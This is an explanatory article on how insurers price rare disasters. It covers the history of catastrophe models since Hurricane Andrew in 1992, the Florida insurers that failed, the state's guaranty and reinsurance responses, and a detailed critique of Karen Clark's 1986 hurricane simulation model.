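# Catastrophe models since Hurricane Andrew and the pricing of risks without loss history

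## How insurers price rare disasters

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters, estimates the damage each would do to insured property, and calculates how likely losses of each size are. Insurers use these models to price hurricane and earthquake insurance, to decide how much protection to buy for themselves, and to judge whether they could survive a very bad year. In 1987, Karen Clark founded the first company to build them, according to Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022). Most insurers kept relying on past losses and underwriters' judgment until August 1992, when Hurricane Andrew struck Florida and cost them about $15.5 billion. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) covers this history. The way insurance normally works is poorly suited to rare disasters, which helps explain why insurers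 changed their minds.

### Premiums, surplus and reinsurance

An insurer has to set its price before it knows its costs. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance Industry Catastrophe Management Practices* (2001) lists what a premium must cover: the claims the insurer expects to pay and the cost of settling them, commissions and other running expenses, taxes and fees, the net cost of reinsurance, and a return for the owners, whose capital is at risk.

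Premiums cover an insurer's claims in an ordinary year, but in a bad year the insurer draws on its surplus, meaning its assets minus its liabilities. If the losses are larger than the surplus, the insurer is insolvent. The Academy's group observed that a shortage of ready cash seldom ruins an insurer after a disaster, because repairs take months and the money goes out slowly.

Reinsurance is insurance that an insurer buys against its own losses. Catastrophe reinsurance usually covers losses from a single event above an agreed amount, up to a limit. The insurer still owes its policyholders the full amount of their claims, whether or not the reinsurer pays. *Measuring and Managing Catastrophe Risk*, by the consulting actuaries Kozlowski and Mathewson, gave an example of how reinsurers priced this cover. In the example, a contract pays up to $25 million once an insurer has lost $25 million in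 one event. If the underwriter expects a storm to use up the whole $25 million once every five years, the premium includes $5 million a year for losses, plus expenses, profit and a margin for risk. Whether $5 million is the right charge for losses depends on whether the underwriter has estimated the frequency of such storms correctly.

Insurers can also pass the risk to investors through a catastrophe bond, whose holders lose some or all of their principal to the insurer if a defined disaster occurs. A company that exists only for this purpose sells the bonds to investors and reinsurance to the insurer. The insurer's premiums give the investors extra return as long as no such disaster occurs. Some bonds pay according to the whole industry's losses instead of the insurer's own, so the insurer bears the risk that the payout won't match its losses.

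### Why past claims work for cars and fail for hurricanes

According to the Academy, insurance is easy to price when claims arrive at a predictable rate and each policyholder's losses are independent of the others'. Car insurance comes close to meeting both conditions. If 100,000 drivers each have a 5% chance of a claim in a given year, the insurer should expect 5,000 claims. If the accidents are independent, the actual number will be within about 140 of that in 19 years out of 20. Claims from the past few years, typically one to five, are then a good guide to next year's.

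If a storm damages all 100,000 insured houses on one stretch of coast once in twenty years on average, the long-run average is again 5,000 claims a year. But most years have no claims, and the year of the storm has 100,000. An insurer that looks back over ten years has a 60% chance of finding no claims. Selling more car policies makes the yearly total steadier relative to its size, but selling more policies on the same coast increases the number of claims in a storm year.

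A longer claims record is of limited help because conditions have changed since the older claims. Clark (1986), in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, gives the example of the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. It caused $364 million of losses, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, yet some estimates put the cost of a repeat in the 1980s above $30 billion. Inflation accounted for only a small part of the increase. The rest arose because people had moved to the city, building methods had changed, and there was far more property to destroy.

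Clark warned that as years pass without a disaster, insurers start competing for business in dangerous places because it looks profitable, and this competition can push the part of the premium meant for catastrophes down to zero.

### How insurers judged hurricanes before 1992

After the great city fires of the 1800s, underwriters marked each insured building with a pin on a map and limited how much they would cover in one block or town. From the 1930s they did the same for windstorms. Kozlowski and Mathewson traced the end of the practice to cost-cutting in the 1960s, although one broker told the trade magazine Business Insurance that some carriers were still using pushpins when Andrew struck. Damaging hurricanes were scarce in those decades and reinsurance was cheap, so most companies bought reinsurance and stopped tracking where their policies were concentrated.

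Insurers used premiums instead of maps to estimate their worst hurricane loss, but premiums are a poor measure of the value of the buildings. Clark recalled in *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today* that Florida's population doubled between 1970 and 1990 and that premiums did not keep pace with the property at risk.

Reinsurers knew even less, typically seeing only an insurer's premiums for a whole state. A reinsurance underwriter of the time told Business Insurance that county figures would have seemed "crazy granular". Reinsurers used the state figures to calculate each insurer's market share, and assumed that an insurer with 3% of Florida's homeowners' premiums would bear 3% of the industry's loss from any Florida storm. That holds only if every insurer's policies are spread across the state in the same way. Kozlowski and Mathewson compared companies' statewide shares with their actual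 homeowners' losses from Andrew and found very little correlation.

Insurers also relied on recent experience. Hurricane Hugo cost them about $4 billion in South Carolina in 1989, when its strongest winds crossed a thinly populated shore. According to Clark in PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016), the industry thought after Hugo that the worst hurricane anywhere on the coast would cost it $7 billion.

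A more formal method for setting homeowners' rates had the same weakness. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which pools insurers' statistics, compared each year's wind losses in a state with all other losses. When a year's wind losses were abnormally high, actuaries removed the excess and spread it over the whole record, about thirty years, as a surcharge on every year. *Homeowners Excess Wind Loads* (Bradshaw and Homan 1992), published shortly before Andrew, showed how much a single storm could change that surcharge. In Connecticut's record from 1961 to 1989, only 1985 counted as abnormal, and the surcharge was 1.4%. When Bradshaw and Homan added one simulated storm of a strength they expected once in fifty years, the surcharge rose to 3.8%.

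Hurricane surcharges based on thirty years of claims could be too high or too low. In South Carolina, the surcharge was too high because it assumed a storm like Hugo would recur every thirty years, though experts thought such a storm came once in a hundred years or less often. In Florida, the surcharge was too low because those thirty years had been unusually calm. Nobody could have found these errors from the claims without the weather record.

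### Averages, return periods and exceedance curves

A catastrophe model starts with the insurer's exposure, which is the location, value, construction and policy terms of everything it covers against a hazard. The model then simulates the effect of thousands of years of disasters on that property. *What Is AAL?* (Sly and Ma, 2013) uses an invented example of only ten years of hurricanes, with losses in millions of dollars.

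| Simulated year | Loss from each storm | Largest single loss | Year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 13, 4 | 13 | 17 |
| 4 | 27, 7 | 27 | 34 |
| 5 | 16, 2, 49, 32 | 49 | 99 |
| 6 | 43, 11, 13 | 43 | 67 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 9 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 10 | 7, 22 | 22 | 29 |

Losses over the ten simulated years total $357 million, so the average annual loss is $35.7 million. The insurer must collect at least this much each year, before expenses, to break even in the long run. Losses are below this average in seven of the ten years.

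The exceedance curve gives, for each loss size, the probability that a year's total loss is larger. The total is above $50 million in three of the ten years (years 5, 6 and 9), so the probability is 30%. The return period is one divided by that probability, here 3.3 years. Using each year's largest single loss instead of its total produces a different curve, which *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) calls the occurrence exceedance curve.

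| Loss above | Chance for the year's total | Return period | Chance for the largest single loss | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80% | 1.25 years | 80% | 1.25 years |
| $30 million | 50% | 2 years | 40% | 2.5 years |
| $50 million | 30% | 3.3 years | 10% | 10 years |
| $90 million | 10% | 10 years | 0% | none in ten years |

The gap between the two curves matters when the insurer buys reinsurance. If its reinsurance covers only single storms that cost more than $50 million, the reinsurer pays nothing in year 5, when four storms cost $99 million in total but none passed the threshold. The insurer's surplus has to withstand the full $99 million.

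The average annual loss can be just as misleading. Sly and Ma compare the hurricane portfolio with one near an earthquake fault, which has losses of $250 million in one year, $150 million in another and nothing in the other eight. Its average is $40 million, close to the hurricane figure. An insurer with a surplus of $120 million would survive all ten hurricane years but fail in either earthquake year.

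Catastrophe models simulate 10,000 years or more because ten years would be too few to estimate a 1-in-100-year loss. In 10,000 simulated years, that loss is the amount exceeded in 100 of them. Insurers choose a return period for planning and call the loss at that return period the probable maximum loss, although larger losses are possible. Before models became common, the term often meant only the total of policy limits in an area multiplied by a percentage someone had picked. The probable maximum loss can be many times the average annual loss. For a hypothetical insurer with $7.2 billion of property, Clark's 1986 model put the average annual hurricane loss at $9 million and the 1-in-100-year loss at $118 million.

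A 1-in-100-year loss has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year, but the term is also easy to misread as a loss that occurs once every hundred years. If the years are independent and the risk does not change, the chance that ten years in a row stay below that loss is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the chance that at least one of them exceeds it is 9.6%. That chance rises to 26% over thirty years and 63% over a hundred. A thirty-year claims record like ISO's therefore has a 74% chance of containing no such year.

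The 1-in-100-year loss differs from the loss caused by a 1-in-100-year storm. Most of the Texas coast is thinly populated, so a storm that rare would usually do modest damage there. In 2016 Clark estimated the state's 1-in-100-year industry loss at around $40 billion, but thought the 1-in-100-year storm could cost more than $150 billion if it came ashore at the wrong point near Galveston or Houston.

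### Three kinds of missing history

Actuaries now accept that past claims are not enough to price rare disasters. In *Catastrophe Risk*, a chapter of the International Actuarial Association's handbook, Clark, Manghnani and Chang (2025) call the standard methods inappropriate for most types of catastrophe. But "no loss history" can mean different things, and a modeler's options depend on which meaning applies.

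Insurers have a long record of American hurricanes but lack usable claims data. Burger, Fitzgerald and colleagues explained in *Incorporating a Hurricane Model into Property Ratemaking* why ISO gave up its old method for hurricanes. Its homeowners' claims data began around 1960, while the weather record went back to the end of the nineteenth century. Of the 61 intense hurricanes that struck the United States between 1900 and 1994, only 17 came after 1959, a yearly rate about a third lower than in the previous sixty years. A modeler can take the frequency and strength of storms from the weather record, then use engineering studies and a current list of properties to convert wind speeds into dollar losses. Claims are still useful for checking the damage estimates, but modelers no longer need them to estimate how often hurricanes strike.

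Records of cyberattacks and the resulting insurance claims exist, but both are short. A modeler with twenty years of data can fit a curve to the small and medium-sized losses. Estimating the 1-in-100-year loss requires extending that curve beyond the data, and curves that fit the data equally well may give very different estimates. The early data may also describe computer systems that nobody uses any more.

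The hardest case is a risk with no record of either the hazard or the claims. Very large losses from AI systems are close to this. Clark, Manghnani and Chang describe a method that needs no past events. The insurer adds up the insured values in the places a severe event could reach, then multiplies the total by the percentage that one event might destroy. The sum of insured values is an upper limit on the loss, but the percentage is a judgment. The method estimates the size of a loss but not its probability. An insurer can use it to check whether it would survive the event, but a reinsurer also needs a frequency, such as "every five years", to set a price.

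## Hurricane Andrew and the insurers that failed in 1992

Hurricane Andrew came ashore near Homestead, Florida, about 20 miles south of downtown Miami, before dawn on August 24, 1992. The small storm crossed the state in four hours and struck Louisiana two days later. Meteorologists first rated it Category 4 on the five-step Saffir-Simpson scale of hurricane winds, and the National Hurricane Center later raised it to Category 5. According to *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998), the storm destroyed more than 28,000 homes, damaged another 107,380 and left 180,000 people homeless. Of the $15.5 billion it cost insurers, $9.8 billion went to Florida homeowners, who filed 280,000 claims averaging about $35,000 each.

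Few people in the industry had thought one storm could cost so much. A.M. Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, later wrote that many weather experts before 1992 had expected even the worst possible American hurricane to cause less than $10 billion of insured damage. Insurers themselves had put the ceiling at $7 billion, possibly because they mistook a planning assumption for an upper limit. The assumption may come from a study listed in the Insurance Research Council's *Research Publications*. The study traced two hypothetical $7 billion hurricanes through the insurance system to see who would pay.

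### How the property at risk had grown

Insured property in Florida's coastal counties was worth $333 billion in 1980 and $872 billion in 1993. The counties' population grew by only 37%, so insured value per resident nearly doubled, from about $43,000 to $83,000 before adjusting for inflation. In 1993, Dade County, which includes Miami, had $161 billion of insured property, and Dade and the two counties to its north had $380 billion combined. Claims from the calm 1970s and 1980s therefore came from much less property than insurers covered by 1993.

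Three months after the storm, Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that it should have surprised nobody. She wrote that Andrew's top winds were nearly the same as Hugo's, but that Dade County alone had more than half as many people as South Carolina. Andrew's later upgrade to Category 5 weakens her comparison of the winds, but not her point about where people lived. She also denied that Andrew was the "Big One". She thought a strong Category 4 hurricane over Long Island and New England, where one had struck in 1938, could cost well over $20 billion.

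### The $13 billion fax

Applied Insurance Research (AIR), the company Clark had founded, ran Andrew through its model on the day of landfall and estimated the loss at $13 billion. Clark did not fully believe the estimate and needed a few hours to find the courage to send it out. AIR faxed it to about 30 clients, most of them London reinsurers, according to Insurance Journal's *'The Phones Started Ringing Right Away'* (2022). One client bet her five pounds that the loss would stay under $6 billion. An underwriter at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, asked how much "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base" could come to.

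Other estimates stayed low for weeks. In mid-September, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) still gave $7.8 billion. Insurers with adjusters on the ground were also slow to raise their estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Prudential Boosts Andrew Damage Estimate* (1992) reported that, a month after landfall, Prudential quadrupled its own estimate to more than $1 billion. Earlier hurricanes had generally caused damage of at most 30% to 40% of insured value, but Andrew was averaging 50%. Clark told Insurance & Technology that the industry took about nine months to absorb the idea of a $13 billion storm.

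The fax is weaker evidence for the model than histories of the industry usually suggest. The people involved describe the number differently. Clark has written that losses "could exceed" $13 billion, whereas Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, have them reaching "as high as" $13 billion. The final bill was higher, so the first statement was true and the second too low. As a best guess, $13 billion was 16% short, much closer than $6 billion or $7.8 billion. But Nicholas Balcombe, the head of a firm of loss assessors, came closer still. The Independent's *Hurricane may cost firms dollars 15bn*, printed the day after landfall, gave his "best educated guess" as $15 billion and mentioned no model. With only one storm to go on, both Balcombe and AIR may have been lucky.

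The estimate also tested only part of the model. AIR already knew where Andrew had struck and roughly how strong it was, so the calculation depended on how much property lay in the path and how badly such winds would damage it. It did not use the model's assumptions about how often storms like Andrew occur. An insurer needs that frequency to set a premium, and no single hurricane could show whether AIR had estimated it correctly.

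The damage component of the models also needed work after Andrew. Investigators found that builders had ignored the building code and that repair costs had risen because materials and tradesmen were scarce, an effect insurers call demand surge. The Florida Senate's *Whether Florida's Insurance Laws are Adequate* (2000) noted that modeling firms had raised their hurricane loss estimates significantly, largely because of Andrew's actual cost. In 1998, Lecomte and Gahagan still called the models "unproven".

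AIR can fairly claim that it had rejected the industry's ceiling on losses before the storm. Its event set, the list of simulated hurricanes in the model, already contained Florida storms costing insurers more than $40 billion. AIR had estimated losses from the value of the buildings instead of premiums.

### The companies that failed

American property and casualty insurers had about $160 billion of capital, roughly ten times the loss from Andrew, so the storm did not threaten the industry as a whole. But the loss was very unevenly spread, and Lecomte and Gahagan name nine insurers that became insolvent as a direct result. Eight were Florida companies. The ninth, MCA, was based in Oklahoma but sold most of its policies in Florida.

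The policy counts below come from Insurance Journal's *Florida's Failing Insurers* (2022), which lists seven of the nine insurers. The last column shows roughly how many homeowners' claims each company could have paid from its surplus without reinsurance, at the average of $35,000 per claim.

| Insurer | Surplus ($ million) | Florida homeowners' policies | Average claims the surplus would cover |
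|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Fire & Casualty | 1.4 | 11,000 | 40 |
| Regency | 1.4 | 10,902 | 41 |
| Nova Southern | 2.0 | 9,300 | 56 |
| Guardian Property & Casualty | 2.2 | 9,355 | 63 |
| First Southern | 2.4 | not listed | 68 |
| Great Republic | 2.5 | 5,395 | 72 |
| Ocean Casualty | 2.5 | 21,000 | 73 |
| Insurance Company of Florida | 4.4 | not listed | 125 |
| MCA (Oklahoma) | 24.0 | 12,000 | 688 |

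A tenth insurer, American Property and Casualty, had a surplus of $2.1 million and failed for a different reason. Florida requires surviving insurers to pay the claims of failed ones, and the company could not afford its share.

Other accounts give between seven and sixteen failures, partly because they were written at different times. The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida's Insurance Net Needs Help After Storm*, from December 1992, lists six bankrupt companies and a seventh, Nova Southern, that had just folded. PropertyCasualty360 reports eight, and separately counts the "technical insolvencies" of subsidiaries whose parent companies rescued them. The Florida Senate's count of ten matches the nine direct failures plus American Property and Casualty. Churney and Ma say that Andrew "contributed to" eleven, a looser criterion that could include a company that was failing anyway.

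According to Insurance Journal, the count of sixteen comes from the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, and covers failures during 1992 and 1993. A count by calendar year can include companies that failed before the storm, and Florida had at least two of those. The Florida Department of Financial Services' receivership records, *First Miami Insurance Company* and *Trans-Florida Casualty Insurance Company*, show that both firms went into liquidation in June 1992, two months before Andrew. The best supported figure is nine direct failures and one indirect, because those companies are named.

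### Would better estimates have saved them?

A warning from a catastrophe model would probably have made little difference to the nine insurers, though their failures are usually blamed on their relying on past claims instead of a model. Six had been founded only in the mid-1980s. All nine had lost money on their policies in the year or two before Andrew, and at most of them surplus had shrunk, by between 9% and 68%. Together they had $43 million of surplus, and the state paid $499 million of Andrew claims for failed insurers.

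Even with a perfect model, Florida Fire & Casualty might not have been able to afford enough reinsurance. The first six companies to fail had about 18,000 Andrew claims, an average of 3,000 each. At $35,000 a claim, a company with 3,000 claims would owe $105 million. If a storm that bad came once in twenty years (a frequency chosen only for illustration), reinsuring the full loss would cost more than $5 million a year before the reinsurer added anything for expenses or profit. That is nearly four times the company's surplus and about $480 a year for each of its policies. Catastrophe cover was also expensive in 1992. A Lloyd's official told The Independent that American insurers were keeping more of their own risk because of its price.

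So with a good estimate, the company's owners would have seen that they could not safely run the business they had. They might have sold fewer policies near Miami, or none. But they could lose no more than their capital, and the state's guaranty fund backed their customers' claims, so they had little reason to pay for protection that would mostly benefit other people. A regulator might have acted on the same estimate, but hardly needed a model to see that 40 average claims would wipe out an insurer with 11,000 policies. In September 1992 a vice president of A.M. Best predicted that the companies that failed would be those with customers concentrated in the area and too little reinsurance, both of which anyone could have checked before the storm.

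Churney and Ma report that only three Florida insurers, all very small, failed after the very active hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, and they give the models part of the credit. By then, though, the state was also reinsuring every home insurer in Florida. And models have not stopped thinly capitalized insurers from failing for other reasons. Insurance Journal lists seven more Florida insurers that failed between 2017 and early 2022, and it attributes those failures to lawsuits, not weather.

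Better estimates would have helped the big insurers far more. State Farm and Allstate together had about half of Florida's property insurance market. State Farm paid $3.6 billion for Andrew, and Allstate paid $2.3 billion. According to Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997), State Farm's home insurance company, the largest in the country, was insolvent until its parent put in money. Prudential had to put $900 million into its own subsidiary. These groups had enough capital to buy more reinsurance or to spread their policies more widely, but they had not tracked how much they covered on that coast. One executive told Gary Kerney of Property Claim Services, which compiles the industry's losses, that he had thought his agents were doing "a bang-up job" as the premiums came in, until the company paid out more than it had made in the previous twenty years.

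### The guaranty fund runs out of money

When an insurer fails in Florida, the Florida Insurance Guaranty Association pays its claims, up to a limit that was then $300,000 per claim. The association raises money by charging other insurers a percentage of their premiums, and the law capped that charge at 2% a year. When Andrew struck, the association had $50 million in cash and could collect another $63 million that year. It expected to be about $500 million short.

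By early December the association had paid out $142 million and was paying another $1 million a day from money reserved for other kinds of insurance. It was covering only living expenses and hardship claims, and some of the people waiting had no roof on their houses. That month the legislature let the association borrow up to $500 million. The city of Homestead issued bonds on the association's behalf, which raised $472.6 million. To repay them, the state added a second 2% charge, which insurers could pass on to their customers. Homeowners with solvent insurers therefore helped pay the failed insurers' claims until the association retired the debt in 1997. The association spent about as much on Andrew as on the 98 other insolvencies it had handled since it opened in 1972.

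Winding up the failed companies took much longer. The Florida Department of Financial Services' *Insurance Company of Florida* records a last round of checks to that company's creditors in June 2016.

### Insurers try to leave

In early 1993 the state's insurance department published a list of 39 insurers that planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 Florida policies. The insurers had lost surplus, reinsurance was scarce or too expensive, and they feared further charges from the guaranty fund. Early on, catastrophe models also made insurance harder to buy. Lecomte and Gahagan write that insurers cut back partly because the models showed they had more at stake in Florida than they had realized.

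Florida responded in November 1992 with an emergency rule that delayed insurers' withdrawals for 90 days. In May 1993, shortly before hurricane season, the state banned insurers from reducing their hurricane risk by canceling or not renewing home insurance. That November the legislature replaced the ban with limits. In a year, an insurer could drop no more than 10% of its homeowners' policies in any county and no more than 5% statewide. Lawmakers meant these limits to last three years, but extended them to 1999 and then to 2001.

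The moratorium gave the state time, but it also discouraged new insurers from entering the market, since they could not be sure of being able to leave. Homeowners who could not find private cover went to an insurer of last resort that the state had created in December 1992. By September 1996 it had 937,000 policies covering $98 billion of property, much of it in the same three southern counties. If it ran short of money after a hurricane, it could charge the private insurers and then their customers.

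### New reinsurance from the state and from Bermuda

Private insurers would not willingly stay in Florida without reinsurance, so in November 1993 the legislature created the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund. Home insurers must buy cover from it at rates that depend on the location and construction of the buildings they insure. After a hurricane, the fund repays part of each insurer's residential losses above a set amount. It pays no tax, so in years with few losses it can build up money faster than a private company could.

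The Florida Senate calculated that if a hurricane caused $10 billion of residential damage, as Andrew did, insurers would pay $4.15 billion and the fund, as it stood in 2000, would pay $5.85 billion. But much of the fund's ability to pay depended on borrowing. At the end of 1997 it had about $2 billion in cash and expected to be able to borrow $6 billion. It would repay the debt by charging insurers up to 4% of premiums on most kinds of property and casualty insurance, so Floridians would bear a large part of the cost of the next great hurricane after it happened.

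Private money came mainly through Bermuda. Reinsurance prices tripled after Andrew, and investors founded Mid Ocean Re there in November 1992, less than three months after landfall. Nine more reinsurers followed, including RenaissanceRe and PartnerRe, and the group raised $4.8 billion, according to Kent in *This time the Sunshine State's issues are man-made*. Kent quotes Robert Hartwig, an insurance economist, who says investors held back until someone could model large catastrophes. But Clark says the industry took nine months to accept her loss estimate, and Mid Ocean Re opened well before then, which suggests that high prices were enough to attract the first investors.

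Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) recounts that the new companies used models heavily and that reinsurers in general adopted them before the insurers they covered. Reinsurers that had once asked only for premiums by state now wanted details of the insured properties, and insurers that wanted cover had to collect them.

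## How the first hurricane model computed losses

After Andrew, reinsurers demanded addresses and building details, which were inputs to a calculation that Karen Clark had published in 1986. According to PropertyCasualty360, she had been working at the insurer Commercial Union, which wanted a way to estimate its probable maximum losses. Her program simulated 2,000 years of hurricanes striking a list of insured properties. She cited Don Friedman, who had been simulating storms, floods and earthquakes at the insurer Travelers since the 1960s.

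### Friedman's simulations at Travelers

Friedman thought that a claims record covers only a fixed set of past storms, while the property in their path changes over time. An insurer needs to know what many different storms would do to the property it covers today. In *Computer Simulation in Natural Hazard Assessment*, Friedman (1975) divided the 48 contiguous states into about 85,000 cells, each of 32 to 44 square miles. He assigned census figures on people and houses to the cells and simulated storms crossing them.

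To convert wind speed into damage, he estimated, for each wind speed, the share of houses damaged and the average loss to a damaged house. Multiplying the two gives the share of all house value destroyed, shown in the last column below. Modelers call the relation between wind speed and that share a vulnerability function.

| Peak gust (mph) | Houses damaged | Average loss to a damaged house | Loss across all houses |
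|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 80 | 8.4% | 2.9% | 0.24% |
| 100 | 25% | 3.9% | 0.98% |
| 120 | 51% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 140 | 72% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| 160 | 100% | 16% | 16% |

Losses rise much faster than the wind does. When the peak gust doubles from 80 to 160 mph, the loss grows about 66-fold.

Friedman then simulated 160 hurricanes, with five strengths at each of 32 landfall points from south Texas to North Carolina. Southern Florida had the worst wind damage. A very strong hurricane near Houston would expose more than a million houses to gusts of 60 mph or more, but many of them stood well inland. Around Miami, about 250,000 houses would face gusts of 120 mph or more, and the damage would be greater. Seventeen years before Andrew, Friedman also warned that Miami's recent quiet years were misleading, because the hundred-year record showed it had the country's highest potential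 for severe hurricanes.

Simulating the 160 storms gave the damage each would do, but not how likely each was. Friedman knew that he still had to weight each landfall by how often such a storm arrives. In *Insurance and the Natural Hazards*, he had already proposed a way to do this, by computing many 25-year sequences in which disasters struck at irregular intervals. He therefore had the idea of simulating years of losses before Clark did. But according to Insurance Journal's *From Pin Maps to the World Wide Web* (2001), his hurricane model depended on only a small number of simulations. Clark published a probability distribution for each main feature of a hurricane, and she simulated enough years to read the chance of a large loss directly from the results.

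### From landfalls to insured losses

Clark's program begins each simulated year by drawing the number of hurricane landfalls from a negative binomial distribution. She fitted the distribution to the yearly counts in government records of 113 landfalls from 1900 to 1985.

| Landfalls in the year | Years observed | Share of years | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 29 | 33.7% | 32.3% |
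| 2 | 18 | 20.9% | 20.4% |
| 3 | 6 | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 6 | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| 5 or more | 1 | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The distribution has two parameters, s = 5 and p = 0.79. It gives the probability of each number of failures before the fifth success in repeated trials, where each trial succeeds with probability 0.79. Each failure represents a landfall. No landfalls means five successes in a row, which has probability 0.79^5, or 0.31, compared with 0.30 in the record. A single failure can come before any of the five successes, so the probability of one landfall is 5 × 0.21 × 0.79^5, or 0.32.

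Landfalls averaged 1.3 a year with a variance of about 1.6, so they varied more than the simpler Poisson distribution allows. A Poisson distribution describes events that occur independently at a steady rate, and its variance equals its mean. With the same mean, it would give only half the negative binomial's chance of five or more landfalls in a year.

The program next picks a place for each landfall. Clark divided the coast from Texas to Maine into segments of 50 nautical miles. Some segments had no hurricanes in 86 years, so the raw counts would have given them no chance of one in the simulation. She therefore replaced each segment's count with a weighted average of eleven segments. The segment itself has a weight of 0.30, its two neighbors 0.252 each and the next two 0.14 each. The weights then fall to 0.028 and turn slightly negative at the edges, which helps keep the averaging from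 flattening real peaks. An empty segment beside one with two hurricanes gets a smoothed count of about 0.5 if the other nine are also empty.

The program then draws four features of the storm:

- **Central pressure** matters most. The square of the wind speed is proportional to the difference between the pressure around the storm and the pressure at its center, so doubling that difference strengthens the wind by about 41%. Clark modeled how far the central pressure falls below 29 inches of mercury, using a Weibull distribution, a skewed curve on which very deep storms are rare.
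- **Radius of maximum winds** is the distance from the center to the ring of strongest winds. It follows a normal distribution, with limits that depend on central pressure because severe storms are usually more compact.
- **Forward speed** follows a lognormal distribution. Its average rises with latitude, as does that of the radius.
- **Track angle** follows a normal distribution, which Clark fitted separately for stretches of coast that face different ways.

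The program calculates the storm's maximum wind from these values, moves the storm inland and computes the strongest wind in each zip code. The wind weakens with distance from the ring of strongest winds and with hours since landfall. A damage factor, taken from engineering studies, converts wind speed into the share of value destroyed, and a second factor adjusts that share for the type and age of the buildings. The program multiplies the adjusted share by the insured value in the zip code, then adds up the losses from all zip codes for each storm and from all storms for each year.

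Clark did not print her damage factors, but Friedman's table illustrates the arithmetic. A zip code with $50 million of houses loses about $1.4 million in gusts of 120 mph. Farther inland, where gusts reach 80 mph, houses of the same total value lose about $120,000.

### Where judgment entered

Eighty-six years of records are enough to estimate how many hurricanes reach the United States, but few storms have struck any one place. Clark estimated the pressure distribution for each 100 nautical miles of coast from all the storms within a 400-mile window around it. She called that length "somewhat arbitrary", since other researchers had used 300 or 500 miles. A longer window contains more storms but hides real differences along the coast. Even at 400 miles, some windows contained as few as seven storms, and the last four segments at the Maine end shared the same ten storms.

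Meteorologists chose upper and lower limits for the storm features "somewhat subjectively", in Clark's words. When a draw fell outside the limits, the program discarded it and drew again, because moving it to the nearest limit would have produced too many storms of exactly that strength. Most draws fell inside the limits, but three segments had such narrow limits for track angle that the program might have to redraw about 32% of the time.

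The limit on intensity has a large effect on the worst losses. In Friedman's simulations, a hurricane striking near Miami with a central pressure of 27.5 inches did 56% as much damage as one with 27.0 inches, and one with 28.0 inches did 24% as much. If two meteorologists disagreed by half an inch about the lowest central pressure possible there, the largest simulated loss could be almost twice as high under one estimate as under the other. They could not settle this from the historical record, because the strongest storm in 86 years may not be the strongest possible.

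### What 2,000 simulated years can show

For the hypothetical insurer with $7.17 billion of property, whose average annual loss was $9.0 million, Clark's simulation gave these larger losses.

| Chance of a larger loss in a year | Return period | Loss ($ million) | Simulated years with larger losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 10.0 | 400 |
| 10% | 10 years | 24.2 | 200 |
| 5% | 20 years | 44.8 | 100 |
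| 1% | 100 years | 117.9 | 20 |

The average comes to $1.26 a year for each $1,000 of insured value, a figure Clark suggested insurers could use for the catastrophe part of their premiums. When she divided Louisiana into eight zones, the average loss per $1,000 ranged from $0.50 in the safest zone to $2.84 in the riskiest.

The 1-in-100-year loss has a sizable sampling error because it rests on only the worst 20 of the 2,000 simulated years. Different random numbers would produce a different figure. Across runs, the number of years above the true 1-in-100-year loss averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The true return period of Clark's $117.9 million could therefore be between about 70 and 160 years, at 95% confidence. If everything else in the model is right, and losses rise as steeply around that point as they do between the 20-year and 100-year figures, the true 1-in-100-year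 loss lies between roughly $90 million and $150 million.

Simulating more years reduces this error. With 10,000 years, 100 lie beyond the 1-in-100-year loss, and the range of return periods shrinks to about 82 to 123 years. Clark suggested that modelers short of computing power run about a hundred years at a time and stop when the results no longer change much. With this rule, estimates of rare losses may look settled too early, because a batch of 100 years has a 37% chance of containing no year above the 1-in-100-year loss.

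Simulating more years does not correct errors in the assumptions. A record of 113 landfalls in 86 years leaves the true average number per year uncertain by about 20% in either direction, and a million simulated years would only reproduce whatever average the modeler chose.

Clark's own table may contain an error of this kind. The losses in her 1986 paper match those in a 1985 draft to the thousand dollars, although she changed the model between the two versions. The draft used a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.8 landfalls a year, which would leave 17% of years without one. But the record in the same draft, 108 landfalls from 1900 to 1978, averages only 1.37 a year, and 32% of years had none. Clark replaced that distribution in the 1986 paper, where landfalls average 1.33 a year, and also changed how the program drew pressure, radius and speed.

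Two runs of a random simulation would almost never produce results that close, so Clark probably kept the old table. Unless the 1.8 was a misprint, the simulated years she used to compute her published losses had about a third too many hurricanes. Correcting the frequency alone would cut the average annual loss from $9.0 million to about $6.7 million.

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Clark said that greater computing power had given the models' users an "illusion of accuracy". A loss estimate that barely changes from one run to the next looks precise, even if it is based on the wrong hurricane frequency.

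### Checking a model that has no losses to match

Clark acknowledged that she had "no actual data to compare to the model output," because nobody has observed a company with the same property through a thousand years of hurricanes. Her answer was to test the model's assumptions instead. A modeler can compare simulated storms with historical ones, and calculated damage with insurers' losses from past storms.

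The simulated storms resembled the real ones, but this is weak evidence for the model. Clark had chosen the distributions because they fitted the historical record, so the match mainly shows that the fitting worked. A stronger test would use storms left out of the fitting.

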